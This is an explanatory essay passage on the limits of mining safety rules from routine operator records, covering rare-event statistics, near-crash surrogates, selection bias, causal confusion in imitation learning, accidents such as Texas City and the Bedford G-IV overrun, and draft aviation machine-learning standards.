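Common practice can also be dangerous. UDV, the German insurance industry's accident research group, began its study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because crashes due to short gaps had increased. A rule fitted to driving on those motorways would have copied the behaviour that the researchers wanted to change. A gap that works on most days may also be too short in unusual conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that changes in the environment can put cars in danger even when they all follow RSS.

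Engineers can resolve much of the disagreement by using human data to predict other drivers and setting the car's own limits separately. A car can expect the driver behind to follow at one second without following that closely itself. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) reviews extensions of RSS, including a strategy in which the automated car keeps an extra gap to compensate for human error, so knowledge of how people drive makes it more cautious. Speed is harder to settle this way, because a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it will be slower than the surrounding traffic however well it predicts other drivers. Regulators have to decide whether it should speed, and they can use recordings only to measure how far other drivers exceed the limit.

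The rules still need to be written down when a language model is used for driving. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes driving decisions, and a separate program checks them against formal versions of German traffic rules, including a safe-distance formula similar to RSS. The design keeps the rules out of the model's instructions because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, even programming cars to follow the letter of the law does not ensure low risk. In an example from Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, an object suddenly appears in front of the car. The car must swerve into the next lane if this avoids a crash without causing another, even if it breaks lane-marking rules. Drivers seldom have to do this, so a program that mines thousands of routine drives could infer the rule "never cross a solid line", which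 would forbid the swerve.

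## Rare emergencies and what routine records contain

A longer record would eventually include some emergency swerves, but collecting it could take decades. If an event has probability p in each operation, the chance that it appears at least once in a record of n independent operations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

If an event occurs once in 100,000 operations, the expected number of occurrences in a record of 20,000 operations is np = 0.2. The chance that the record contains at least one example is about 18 per cent, so the analyst will probably have none.

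One example would also be too few to mine a rule from. Collecting 30 would take about 3 million operations on average. That would take eight years at the airline Janakiraman mentions, which has about 1,000 flights a day, and 6,000 years at a hospital that removed 500 gallbladders a year. Even 30 examples might not be enough to show whether the operators' usual response matters. If crews did something else in a tenth of them, the analyst would have three cases to compare with the other 27.

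### What a record without failures can prove

A record without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is often high. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate π compatible with n failure-free operations satisfies (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains, is

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is close to 3/n unless the record is very small. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

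After 20,000 operations without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 6,700. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 operations without a failure. Very small records, such as the surgical robot's record of eight gallbladders, need the exact formula.

The same arithmetic applies when operators skip a step without harm. Suppose they left the tank's valve shut after 400 high-level alarms and the tank never overflowed. The chance of an overflow each time could still be as high as 1 in 133. That limit holds only for conditions like those on record, so if the inflow was normal on all 400 occasions, it doesn't apply to an upset.

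### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rare events also make learning inefficient. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating which small change to its settings would improve its performance, averaged over many examples. If only a tiny share ρ of the examples are dangerous, the ordinary ones add random noise to the estimate but contribute nothing to the average improvement in safety. Liu and Feng proved that the variance of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the algorithm ignored the ordinary examples, or at least a million times if one example in a million is dangerous. They assumed that ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones, which they consider realistic early in training.

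Training only on the critical examples as a remedy requires somebody to decide which those are. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn how drivers avoid a crash. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of ordinary driving. Choosing the right examples therefore requires some of the knowledge that the algorithm is supposed to find.

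Programs that mine formulas don't have this problem with noise, but they still need examples of upsets, because any rule about upsets fits a log that contains none. The same was true of the valve's deadline.

### Margins, recoveries and untried responses

Routine records can show some of what operators know about emergencies. Suppose a tank overflows at 8 metres and an upset raises the level by 1 metre every 40 seconds. Holding the level at 5 metres instead of 7 gives operators two minutes before the tank overflows, rather than 40 seconds. The data historian records that margin every day, even if an upset never happens. To find out whether operators keep the margin for safety, an analyst could check whether they lower the level further when upstream equipment is unstable.

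Routine records sometimes contain recoveries from small upsets, such as the flights that were becoming too fast until the crew corrected them. These recoveries are useful evidence of what operators do early in a disturbance, but they may be a poor guide to a larger one, because the response can change completely. For example, an operator can open the tank's valve further only until it is fully open, and then has to slow or stop the pump.

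A record can't contain the response to an event that nobody on record ever faced. If the liquid in a tank decomposes at a temperature higher than any in the log, the log won't contain that limit or the remedy, such as flooding the tank with cold water. An experienced operator or the chemist who chose the liquid might know both.

### Near-crashes as substitutes for crashes

Because crashes are rare, road safety researchers have also studied near-crashes, which are roughly 10 to 15 times as common. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) tested whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes, using data from the 100-Car study, which fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy. A near-crash was any event in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate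 close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. The recordings contained 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes.

Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23 per cent increase in that driver's expected number of crashes. Every contributing factor that Guo and colleagues found in crashes, such as drowsiness or an icy road, also appeared in near-crashes. When they estimated how much a factor raised the risk, adding near-crashes made the estimate more precise but always lower than the one from crashes alone. They suggest treating the combined estimate as a lower bound. One likely reason for the bias is that a driver who is looking away is less able to avoid a crash at the last moment.

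Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects that the two kinds of event have different causes. In the same data, the weather in crashes and near-crashes matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. For the events that set off the danger, such as an object in the road, the correlation was only 0.18. Other differences were also large:

| | Crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reacted | 66% | 95% |
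| Driver reacted, conflict with the vehicle ahead | 36% | 100% |
| No other moving vehicle involved | 54% | 8% |
| Light traffic | 59% | 32% |

However, a comparison published by the National Academies Press found no significant difference in traffic density, average speed or the manoeuvre before the event.

Guo and colleagues had already argued that a driver's last-second reaction is not a risk factor that starts an event, so the difference in reactions does not show that the causes differ. Knipling answers that absent or faulty reactions made up 65 per cent of the known driver errors behind serious truck crashes in a national study. Knipling has the better argument for someone mining records for safety rules, because the operator's response is often what the rule has to specify.

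The way researchers search for near-crashes also affects which ones they find. Knipling cites a truck study in which a sleeping driver was the main cause of only 1 of 915 recorded events, compared with 3.8 per cent of serious truck crashes. A sleeping driver does not brake hard or swerve, so a program that searches for sudden manoeuvres has little to detect. A plant that searched its log for bursts of operator actions to find near misses would likewise miss cases in which the operator never noticed the problem.

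Knipling accepts a narrower use of near-crashes, such as comparing hard braking with collisions between cars in traffic. Comparing events of similar severity may also help, though severity is difficult to judge. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, note that a near-crash has no impact to measure and that drivers often react more strongly than they need to. The most recent reply to the objection, the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger American study. It supports using near-crashes to study moderate and severe events, but leaves extreme crashes, which routine records are least likely to contain, to future research.

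### Extrapolating from close calls

A count of near-crashes gives the same weight to a car that came within a second of a collision and one that came within a tenth of a second. Extreme-value methods use the difference. The analyst takes the shortest time to collision in each encounter, keeps those below a threshold of s seconds, and fits a curve to how quickly they become rarer towards zero. With the usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that one of these close calls is a crash is

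P(crash) = (1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ describes how widely the close calls are spread, and ξ describes the shape of the curve's tail. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a definite point, and if that point falls short of a collision, the method predicts no crashes.

Extreme value theory is attractive because the data need not include a crash. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to data from a 250,000-kilometre field test and got a reasonable match with crash statistics for rear-end collisions.

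In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) used simulated close calls instead to predict crash rates. Their driver model had learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic in 19 countries. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, where police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year. When they fitted a curve to each hour and averaged the results, the prediction fell within the 95 per cent range for the observed rate at all five junctions. They predicted 4.25 crashes a year at the junction with the most crashes, where the observed rate was 2.67, and 0.24 at another, where it was 0.67.

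When Liu and colleagues combined the five hours before fitting the curve, only three of the five predictions fell within the range. At the junction with 0.67 crashes a year, the fitted curve ended about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, so the method predicted no crashes. The method is promising, but this test was easy to pass. Three years of records contain few crashes, so the ranges are very wide. A junction with three crashes in that time has a range of 0.21 to 2.92 a year, and a guess of 1.5 a year would have been within range at all five junctions.

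The researchers also tried scaling up the simulated drivers' crashes directly to a yearly rate. This gave no crashes at three junctions, 1,752 a year at the fourth and 47,304 at the fifth. The figure of 1,752 comes from a single crash in five simulated hours, which is too short a time to estimate a rate of about one crash a year, even with a perfect simulator. But the fifth junction had 27 crashes in five hours, too many to be chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the scarcity of crashes in the training data, which was mostly uneventful driving. The model had learned to produce realistic close calls but not realistic crashes.

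### Failures missing from the record

Extrapolating from close calls to crashes can go badly wrong if the two come from different situations. In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud applied an extreme-value method to rear-end events in the 100-Car data. The near-crashes implied 0.07 to 0.09 expected crashes, but 14 had occurred. Only 29 of the 384 near-crashes had usable radar data, and all 29 happened at higher speeds, while all but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic.

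More crashes in the data would not necessarily have helped. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, concluded that the rear-end crashes they examined had little relevance to improving road safety.

Abraham Wald's reasoning about missing bombers shows how selection can make the greater danger look smaller. Suppose gunfire hits 100 aircraft in the engine and another 100 in the fuselage, and 50 of those hit in the engine return, compared with 95 of those hit in the fuselage. The returning aircraft have almost twice as many fuselage hits as engine hits, although engine hits are far more dangerous. To infer that danger from the survivors, an analyst has to assume something about where the hits fell on all the aircraft, including those that were lost. In inverse constraint learning, the known reward provides the equivalent baseline,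 because it indicates what operators would have done if nothing were forbidden.

Missing records of failures can also make a dangerous practice look safe. Suppose crews use a shortcut in 1,000 upsets and the tank overflows in 50 of them. If the plant hands the records of those 50 to accident investigators and leaves them out of its archive, an analyst finds 950 uses of the shortcut and no overflow. The rule of three would put the risk below about 1 in 300, when it is really 1 in 20. The estimate is wrong even though the archive holds 95 per cent of the upsets, because the outcome determined which records are missing.

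Researchers sometimes remove failures or difficult cases from their data. The collection of gallbladder surgery videos left out operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, and Li's analysis of the pipeline log dropped events that occurred fewer than ten times in a year.

### Interviews, investigations, staged faults and generated scenarios

Interviews can cover far more operations than a plant's archive. An operator who has carried out 1,000 operations a year for 20 years has an 18 per cent chance of having seen an event that occurs once in 100,000 operations. Thirty such operators, if they worked separate shifts, have carried out 600,000 operations and together can expect to have seen about six such events. Interviewers using the critical decision method ask about these incidents directly, although the accounts depend on memory.

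Accident investigations start from failures that are missing from routine logs. The national truck study that Knipling cites examined a representative sample of fatal and injury crashes and found that sleep was the main cause of 19 per cent of those in which the truck left the road. The figure for rear-end crashes was 1 per cent or less. A search for sudden manoeuvres could hardly have established this. But investigators who study only accidents can't tell how often the same behaviour ends safely, so they need routine records for comparison.

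Researchers can also stage the event in a simulator. The Flight Safety Foundation describes two scenarios based on real incidents and accidents. In one, a landing gear warning interrupts the approach of an aircraft running short of time and fuel. In the other, ice blocks the airspeed sensors, the automatic flight system fails and a stall warning briefly appears. But designers can only stage what has already happened or what somebody has imagined.

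Programs can now generate rare events in much larger numbers. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model turns a description, such as a car cutting in at a short distance, into a formula. A second program alters a traffic scene until it satisfies the formula, and calculates how the car under test could respond. For cut-ins and sudden braking ahead, 71 per cent of attempts produced a valid scenario. For turning vehicles, the rate was 13 per cent on one dataset and 2 per cent or less on another. Starting from written descriptions, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the data could represent.

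Training an automated driving system on these scenarios made it fail less often in critical situations, and how much less depended on the following distance that Zeng and colleagues required in the response. The scenarios are therefore useful for testing or teaching a rule, but they contain no driver's knowledge of how to respond. An analyst who mined them would recover the following distance the researchers chose, much as algorithms in the highway benchmark recover a speed limit its designers chose.

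### What operators know about events they have never met

About 82 per cent of the operators in the interview example have never faced the event. They may still know what to do from training, from colleagues' stories or from understanding the equipment, but they may not be able to do it in time. Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a formerly experienced operator who now mostly monitors an automated process may be an inexperienced one when she has to take over. If that is right, neither recent logs nor a good interview would show how well she would perform.

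Surprise also makes emergencies harder to handle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which 18 pilots dealt with a stall, a sudden change in wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly when these events surprised them. A pilot who performs a procedure well in an expected test may therefore perform it less well in a real emergency.

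In another simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more severely startled responded more slowly to a secondary listening task. This relationship did not appear in comparisons of whole scenarios, perhaps because the scenarios also differed in workload and manual control.

Standard simulator training may not prepare pilots for stalls that surprise them in service. *Negative transfer of training* describes a possible hazard if these stalls differ too much from the ones trainees enter at their own pace. Response times mined from recordings of such training would then be a poor guide to how quickly pilots respond to an unexpected stall.

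Interviews can therefore show what operators know to do, while surprise tests can show whether they do it in time. Tank operators might all say, correctly, that they should open the valve at once in an upset. A surprise simulator test might show that they take 45 seconds to open it, when the tank overflows 40 seconds after the alarm. A rule to open the valve within 40 seconds would be correct but of little use to them. Lowering the alarm from 7 metres to 6.5 would give them 60 seconds.

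## How mined rules are validated and how validation fails

Operators could easily follow the 55-second valve rule mined from the tank's log, but in a fast upset it would let the tank overflow. Researchers can look for such faults before anyone relies on a rule. They can compare the rule with records they kept back from mining, ask experts to approve it, run it in a simulator, replay past incidents against it, or try it at work and record what happens. These tests run roughly from weakest to strongest, and the valve rule could pass all of them:

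| Test | When the 55-second rule would pass | Errors the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | The new alarms were also ordinary ones | Habits and conditions that the old and new records share |
| Experts' approval | The expert pictures an ordinary alarm | Cases the expert doesn't think of, and mistaken beliefs that experts share |
| Simulator | Nobody simulates the upset | Dangers that the model leaves out |
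| Past incidents | No past upset was fast enough | Accidents unlike any on record |
| Prospective trial | No fast upset happens during the trial | Harm too rare to appear in the trial |

The order is rough. A simulator that includes the upset would expose the fault in minutes, while a one-month trial would probably contain no upset.

Approval by trained people may be weaker evidence that a rule is sound than it seems. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues tended to approve rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in a formal language called Z, who tended to reason informally from what they knew when a formula referred to real-world things. An engineer reading a rule about a familiar valve could easily do the same.

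An analyst can replay an incident to check whether a rule would have forbidden what the operators did. But the recording doesn't show what would have happened if they had acted differently, so the analyst needs a model of the plant to find out whether the rule would have prevented the harm.

A prospective trial measures the harm directly, but it must be very large when harm is rare. Suppose bile duct injuries occur in 4 of every 1,000 gallbladder operations and a new rule would halve them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 11,700 operations with the rule and as many without it.

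Few studies test a mined safety rule prospectively, and none of the field studies described earlier did. The closest available count comes from Siu and colleagues' review, in which none of 25 papers had checked whether outsiders could read their rules, a much easier test to arrange than a trial. Researchers usually test constraint-learning algorithms in simulators, often against a limit they chose themselves. Van der Hoorn and the team that studied the Alberta boiler went further by discussing their findings with plant staff. Researchers have tested GoNoGoNet on past injuries and begun a randomised trial of it, but its zones come from surgeons' judgement, not from mining.

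### When normal practice is unsafe

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people on board died. The crew had left the gust lock on, which holds the elevator, ailerons and rudder still while the aircraft is parked. The control check that pilots must make before take-off would have revealed this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM*, the pilots had not made a complete check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs in the aircraft.

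The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks flight by flight. In 176 take-offs, including the last, the crew made two complete checks and 16 partial ones. Both complete checks came in the first 14 take-offs.

Before the accident, an analyst with only this aircraft's recordings would have found 173 take-offs without a complete check and no harm. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 58 per take-off. Even that figure is of little use in judging the value of the check, because the check matters only when something is holding the controls, and presumably nothing was on the earlier flights.

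Recordings from other crews would have shown that the Bedford crew was unusual. After the accident, the National Business Aviation Association analysed 143,756 flights made by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. According to its report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), crews made only a partial check on 15.62 per cent of flights and no check on 2.03 per cent, which leaves about 82 per cent with a full check. The sample may make business aviation look more careful than it was, because only about 1 per cent of operators had a flight data monitoring programme.

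The accident changed practice only slightly. The share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.80 per cent before the accident to 1.47 per cent after the preliminary report. But the share with an incomplete or missing check was 17.66 per cent before the final report and 17.58 per cent in the three months after it. Flying magazine pointed out that nobody could tell why crews skipped the checks, largely because the flight data were anonymous.

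At BP's Texas City refinery, even records from several crews would have been misleading. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) examined computer records of the unit's 19 start-ups over five years, including that one. The written procedure told operators to fill the tower until its level gauge read 50 per cent, or about 6.5 feet. According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the liquid rose above the gauge's range, which ended at about 9 feet, in 15 of the 19 start-ups, and stayed there for more than an hour in eight of those. The pressure also exceeded its alarm limit in 14 start-ups. Only one start-up kept both the level and the pressure within range, and none of the 18 before the explosion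 led to an investigation.

A program that accepted only rules satisfied by every start-up would have rejected the written limits. A one-class method, which treats rare behaviour as anomalous, might have flagged the one start-up that stayed within those limits.

The operators also kept the level high for safety, because running the tower too low could damage the furnace. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and was active for more than 50 hours, while the low-level alarm went off nine times and was active for about five hours. An algorithm could have correctly inferred from this that operators were avoiding low levels. But this practice made an overflow more likely, and the CSB concluded that the operators did not know that a high level was dangerous. Showing that a mined rule prevents one kind of harm is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

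### When hidden protection looks like low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

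Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on another 4,352. It scored best of the five methods they compared: given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the patient who died as higher risk about 86 per cent of the time. But it also rated asthma patients as lower risk. Correcting this error would probably lower the score slightly, because the asthma patients in the test group had presumably received the same intensive care.

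The earlier project had rejected its most accurate model, a neural network. Its researchers could have corrected the asthma error, but they couldn't tell what similar errors the network contained. In the readable model, an expert can remove the effect of asthma or change it by hand. Caruana and colleagues noticed the model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but said this needed further investigation.

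A plant's log could lead to the same error. Suppose a second operator always watches the tank when it holds an unstable liquid. The log would probably not mention the second operator, but it might show fewer overflows with that liquid than with a harmless one. A program could then infer that the unstable liquid needs less attention.

### When a rule depends on a by-product of the action

A program can also treat the effect of an operator's action as its cause. The standard example is a car controller trained on images that include the dashboard. The brake light comes on as soon as the driver brakes and stays on while she keeps braking, so it predicts most of the braking in the recordings. The program can learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, it then fails to start braking for a pedestrian because the light is off. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman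 and Levine, 2019) calls this causal misidentification.

In one experiment, researchers added a symbol for the previous action to the screen of the video game Pong. A program trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. The researchers found the same pattern in results that Wang and colleagues had published on simulated driving. A controller that also received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings than one that didn't (0.83 compared with 0.99). When driving, the controller with the path covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied widely.

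A similar by-product could appear in the tank's log. Suppose an operator has to switch the valve to manual control before opening it. The rule "whenever the valve is in manual, it opens within 5 seconds" might hold in every episode. An automatic controller that followed this rule would wait for someone to switch the valve to manual, and the tank would overflow.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is about causes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that much of it is covariate shift, where the learner's own actions take it into situations that are rare in the training data, as happened with the early flight and crane clones. The paper proposes measuring this shift and correcting for it directly, but accepts that a hidden common cause would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable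 Confounding* (2025) explains the brake light this way, with the hazard on the road as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. A hidden common cause is more worrying for operator records, because they often leave out what the operator saw, and collecting more of the same records would not add it.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs the expert uses. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. They train one network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs, which gives a different controller for each set. They find situations where the controllers' actions differ most and ask the expert what to do. If no expert is available, they run the controllers on the task and compare the results. An interviewer could get similar information by asking the tank operator whether she would still want the valve open if it were in automatic mode.

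### When equipment sets the limit

People who control a robot arm with a joystick often have to switch modes to move it in different directions. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* that this makes the operators' demonstrations slow and broken into segments. A program could mine the rule that the arm never moves along all its axes at once, and every new joystick recording would confirm it.

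Li and colleagues compared two robots trained on such demonstrations to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. One copied the recorded movements and took 100 seconds. The other learned only how close each position was to completing the task, could move freely, and took 12 seconds. The joystick had caused most of the slowness. The faster movement might not be safe near people, since a limit imposed only by the equipment may still prevent some injuries.

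How quickly a machine responds also affects the limit an algorithm infers. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* with two simulated cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. One could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. Using about 200 demonstrations from each, the algorithm inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile car, which had to start avoiding the obstacle earlier. Applying that region to the agile car would keep it out of places where it could drive safely.

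For the tank, the mistake can be dangerous in the other direction. Suppose the tank overflows at 8.5 metres, and a fast valve that holds surges to 0.2 metres lets operators run at up to 8.3 metres. If the plant mined that limit and later fitted a slower valve that allowed surges of 0.5 metres, the tank could overflow. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning limits from several systems that respond at different speeds and forbidding only what all the limits forbid. This should bring the result closer to the point where harm occurs, but they leave the approach to future work. Engineers would still have to add a margin for their own valve.

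At Texas City, the apparent limit came from the level gauge, which covered only about 5 feet near the bottom of the tower. The operator at the control board told investigators he believed the tower was safe as long as he kept the level within the gauge's range. The gauge could not show how far the level had risen above that range, so a program that mined its readings could have mistaken the top of that range for a safety limit. The readings were also wrong. Ten minutes before the tower overflowed, the gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling, while the actual level was 158 feet.

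### Why held-out accuracy misses these failures

Testing a rule on held-out records measures how often it agrees with operators in situations like those already on record. To judge whether the rule prevents harm, an engineer needs a different quantity:

P(harm | do(break the rule)) − P(harm | do(follow the rule)).

Here "do" means that somebody sets the action regardless of what the operator would have chosen. The difference is positive if following the rule makes harm less likely. Held-out accuracy measures how well the rule agrees with what operators did, not this difference, and a larger sample from the same operators only makes that measure more precise.

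If an analyst splits the records at random, both parts contain the same habits. Held-out flights from the Bedford jet would also lack control checks, and held-out asthma patients would also have received intensive care. Every recorded dashboard would still include the brake light, and every demonstration would still come from the same joystick. If a plant's operators clear alarms by changing the alarm limits, they would do so in both parts of the log, so a rule to change the limit would score well on the held-out records.

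Analysts can make the test harder by holding out a whole crew, plant or type of equipment. At Bedford, comparing the crew with other operators would have shown that skipping the check was unusual. Testing on a second robot with a different control system could reveal the limits of the joystick. But this method would not have helped with the asthma rule if other hospitals also sent patients with asthma to intensive care. And when two groups differ, the comparison doesn't show which is safer.

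### Hazard analysis and physical models

Hazard analysis starts from the ways equipment can cause harm rather than from what operators usually do. For the Texas City tower, an engineer would ask what happens if the level is too low or too high, then check whether each mined rule makes either more likely. This check would have exposed the problem with a rule that protected only the furnace.

But a hazard analysis can be wrong if its assumptions about the equipment are wrong. Gulfstream had designed a mechanism to stop the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees while the gust lock was on, so the Bedford crew should have had little engine power. After the accident, tests on nine other G-IVs showed that the levers could move three to four times as far. The NTSB recommended guidance on the limits of approving a design by reviewing its drawings. An analyst who relied on the drawings might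 have concluded that the gust lock already had a reliable backup and that the control check added little.

A physical model can reveal a contradiction that operators have come to accept. At 10:10 a.m. on the day of the Texas City explosion, instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving through the valve that controlled its level. The second figure was false, because there was probably no flow out. Even so, the two readings implied that about 660 barrels an hour were collecting in the tower, unless liquid was leaving by another route. The level gauge reading, however, fell from 97 to 79 per cent between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. A program that compared the flows with the level could have raised a warning without any record of earlier start-ups. The CSB noted that the start-up procedure did not require this calculation or explain how to do it.

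Hazard analysis and physical models are probably the best defences where engineers understand the equipment well, because they do not depend on operators' habits being safe. These methods are less useful in medicine, where no equation gives a patient's risk of death without treatment.

### Interviews and deliberate counterexamples

Asking experts about each mined rule can reveal a cause missing from the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how the pneumonia researchers took the asthma rule to the doctors at their next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and attributed it to the intensive care. They also suggested that people with asthma might pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

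That rule was easy to question because it contradicted what the doctors already believed. At Texas City, operators would probably have defended keeping the level in the tower high, but they would also have explained that this was meant to protect the furnace. An engineer could then have asked how it affected the risk of an overflow. An interviewer should therefore ask which danger a rule prevents, as well as whether the expert agrees with it.

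Searching deliberately for counterexamples can reveal cases that nobody thought to mention. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that alternates between mining a rule from simulated runs and searching for a run that breaks it. For example, the method can look for unwanted oscillation by mining the rule that a signal settles to a steady value. Each failed version of the rule directs the search towards behaviour missing from the earlier runs. The method found a bug in an industrial model of an engine's air supply, and a designer confirmed it.

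Jin and colleagues acknowledge that for most systems of this kind, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a violation whenever one exists, so a search that finds none supports the rule but doesn't prove it. As with the valve's deadline, engineers also need to search for runs that obey the rule and still cause harm.

Engineers can also show counterexamples to an expert. The program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* asks a person to judge traces that some of its candidate rules accept and others reject. It can also ask in plain language whether, for example, an event is missing or in the wrong order. In tests on 36 target rules, the program started with ten labelled traces and needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was allowed. Correct answers to the plain-language questions reduced the number of traces by up to 16 per cent. Incorrect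 answers never prevented the program from finding the rule when it used them only to decide which candidates to try first.

That is few enough questions for an interview, but the researchers used a simulated teacher that always gave the correct label. The program discards every candidate rule that conflicts with a label, so a single wrong label could eliminate the correct rule. If a Texas City operator had accepted a trace with the level above the gauge's range, the program would have discarded the written limit. The questions would have worked better if an engineer had first used a model of the tower to label the traces that ended in an overflow.

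### What standards require

Aviation standards traditionally start with what a system has to do, and engineers trace each piece of software back to those requirements. Machine learning makes this difficult because developers can't directly trace the details of a trained model to a requirement. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing joint guidelines to address this problem. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises the draft as it stood in August 2025.

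Under the draft, developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each function failed. The assessment determines how rigorous development must be, on a scale from E to A, where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers can't use the guidelines for anything that needs level A or B. The first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. A later edition is due to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

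The draft first sets requirements for the whole system, then uses them to guide the choice of data and the performance the model must achieve. Rule mining reverses this order by deriving the requirement from the data. A team training a model on a mined rule would therefore first need to justify the rule as a system requirement. This is a sensible safeguard because the hazard assessment does not depend on what operators usually do.

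The draft is weaker on errors that every operator in the data makes. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model trained to copy take-offs like those of the Bedford crew could meet a high threshold on test data from the same crew and still repeat the crew's errors. The first edition also excludes human factors, although a separate group has begun work on them.

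The ED-324 guidelines are behind schedule. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from 1 August to mid-September 2025. At that time, the two bodies aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

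Engineers who turn a mined rule into ordinary code would presumably follow the existing standards. They could trace the code to the rule, but that would not show that the rule was right.

Process plants have a similar check for changes to procedures. BP's policy at Texas City required a hazard review, called management of change, before anyone revised a start-up procedure or deliberately ran equipment outside its safe limits. If engineers had mined the practice of running the tower at a high level from the logs and proposed it as the new procedure, the policy would have required this review. In practice, managers let operators and supervisors add, remove and alter steps without a review, and the managers certified the written procedure as up to date every year.
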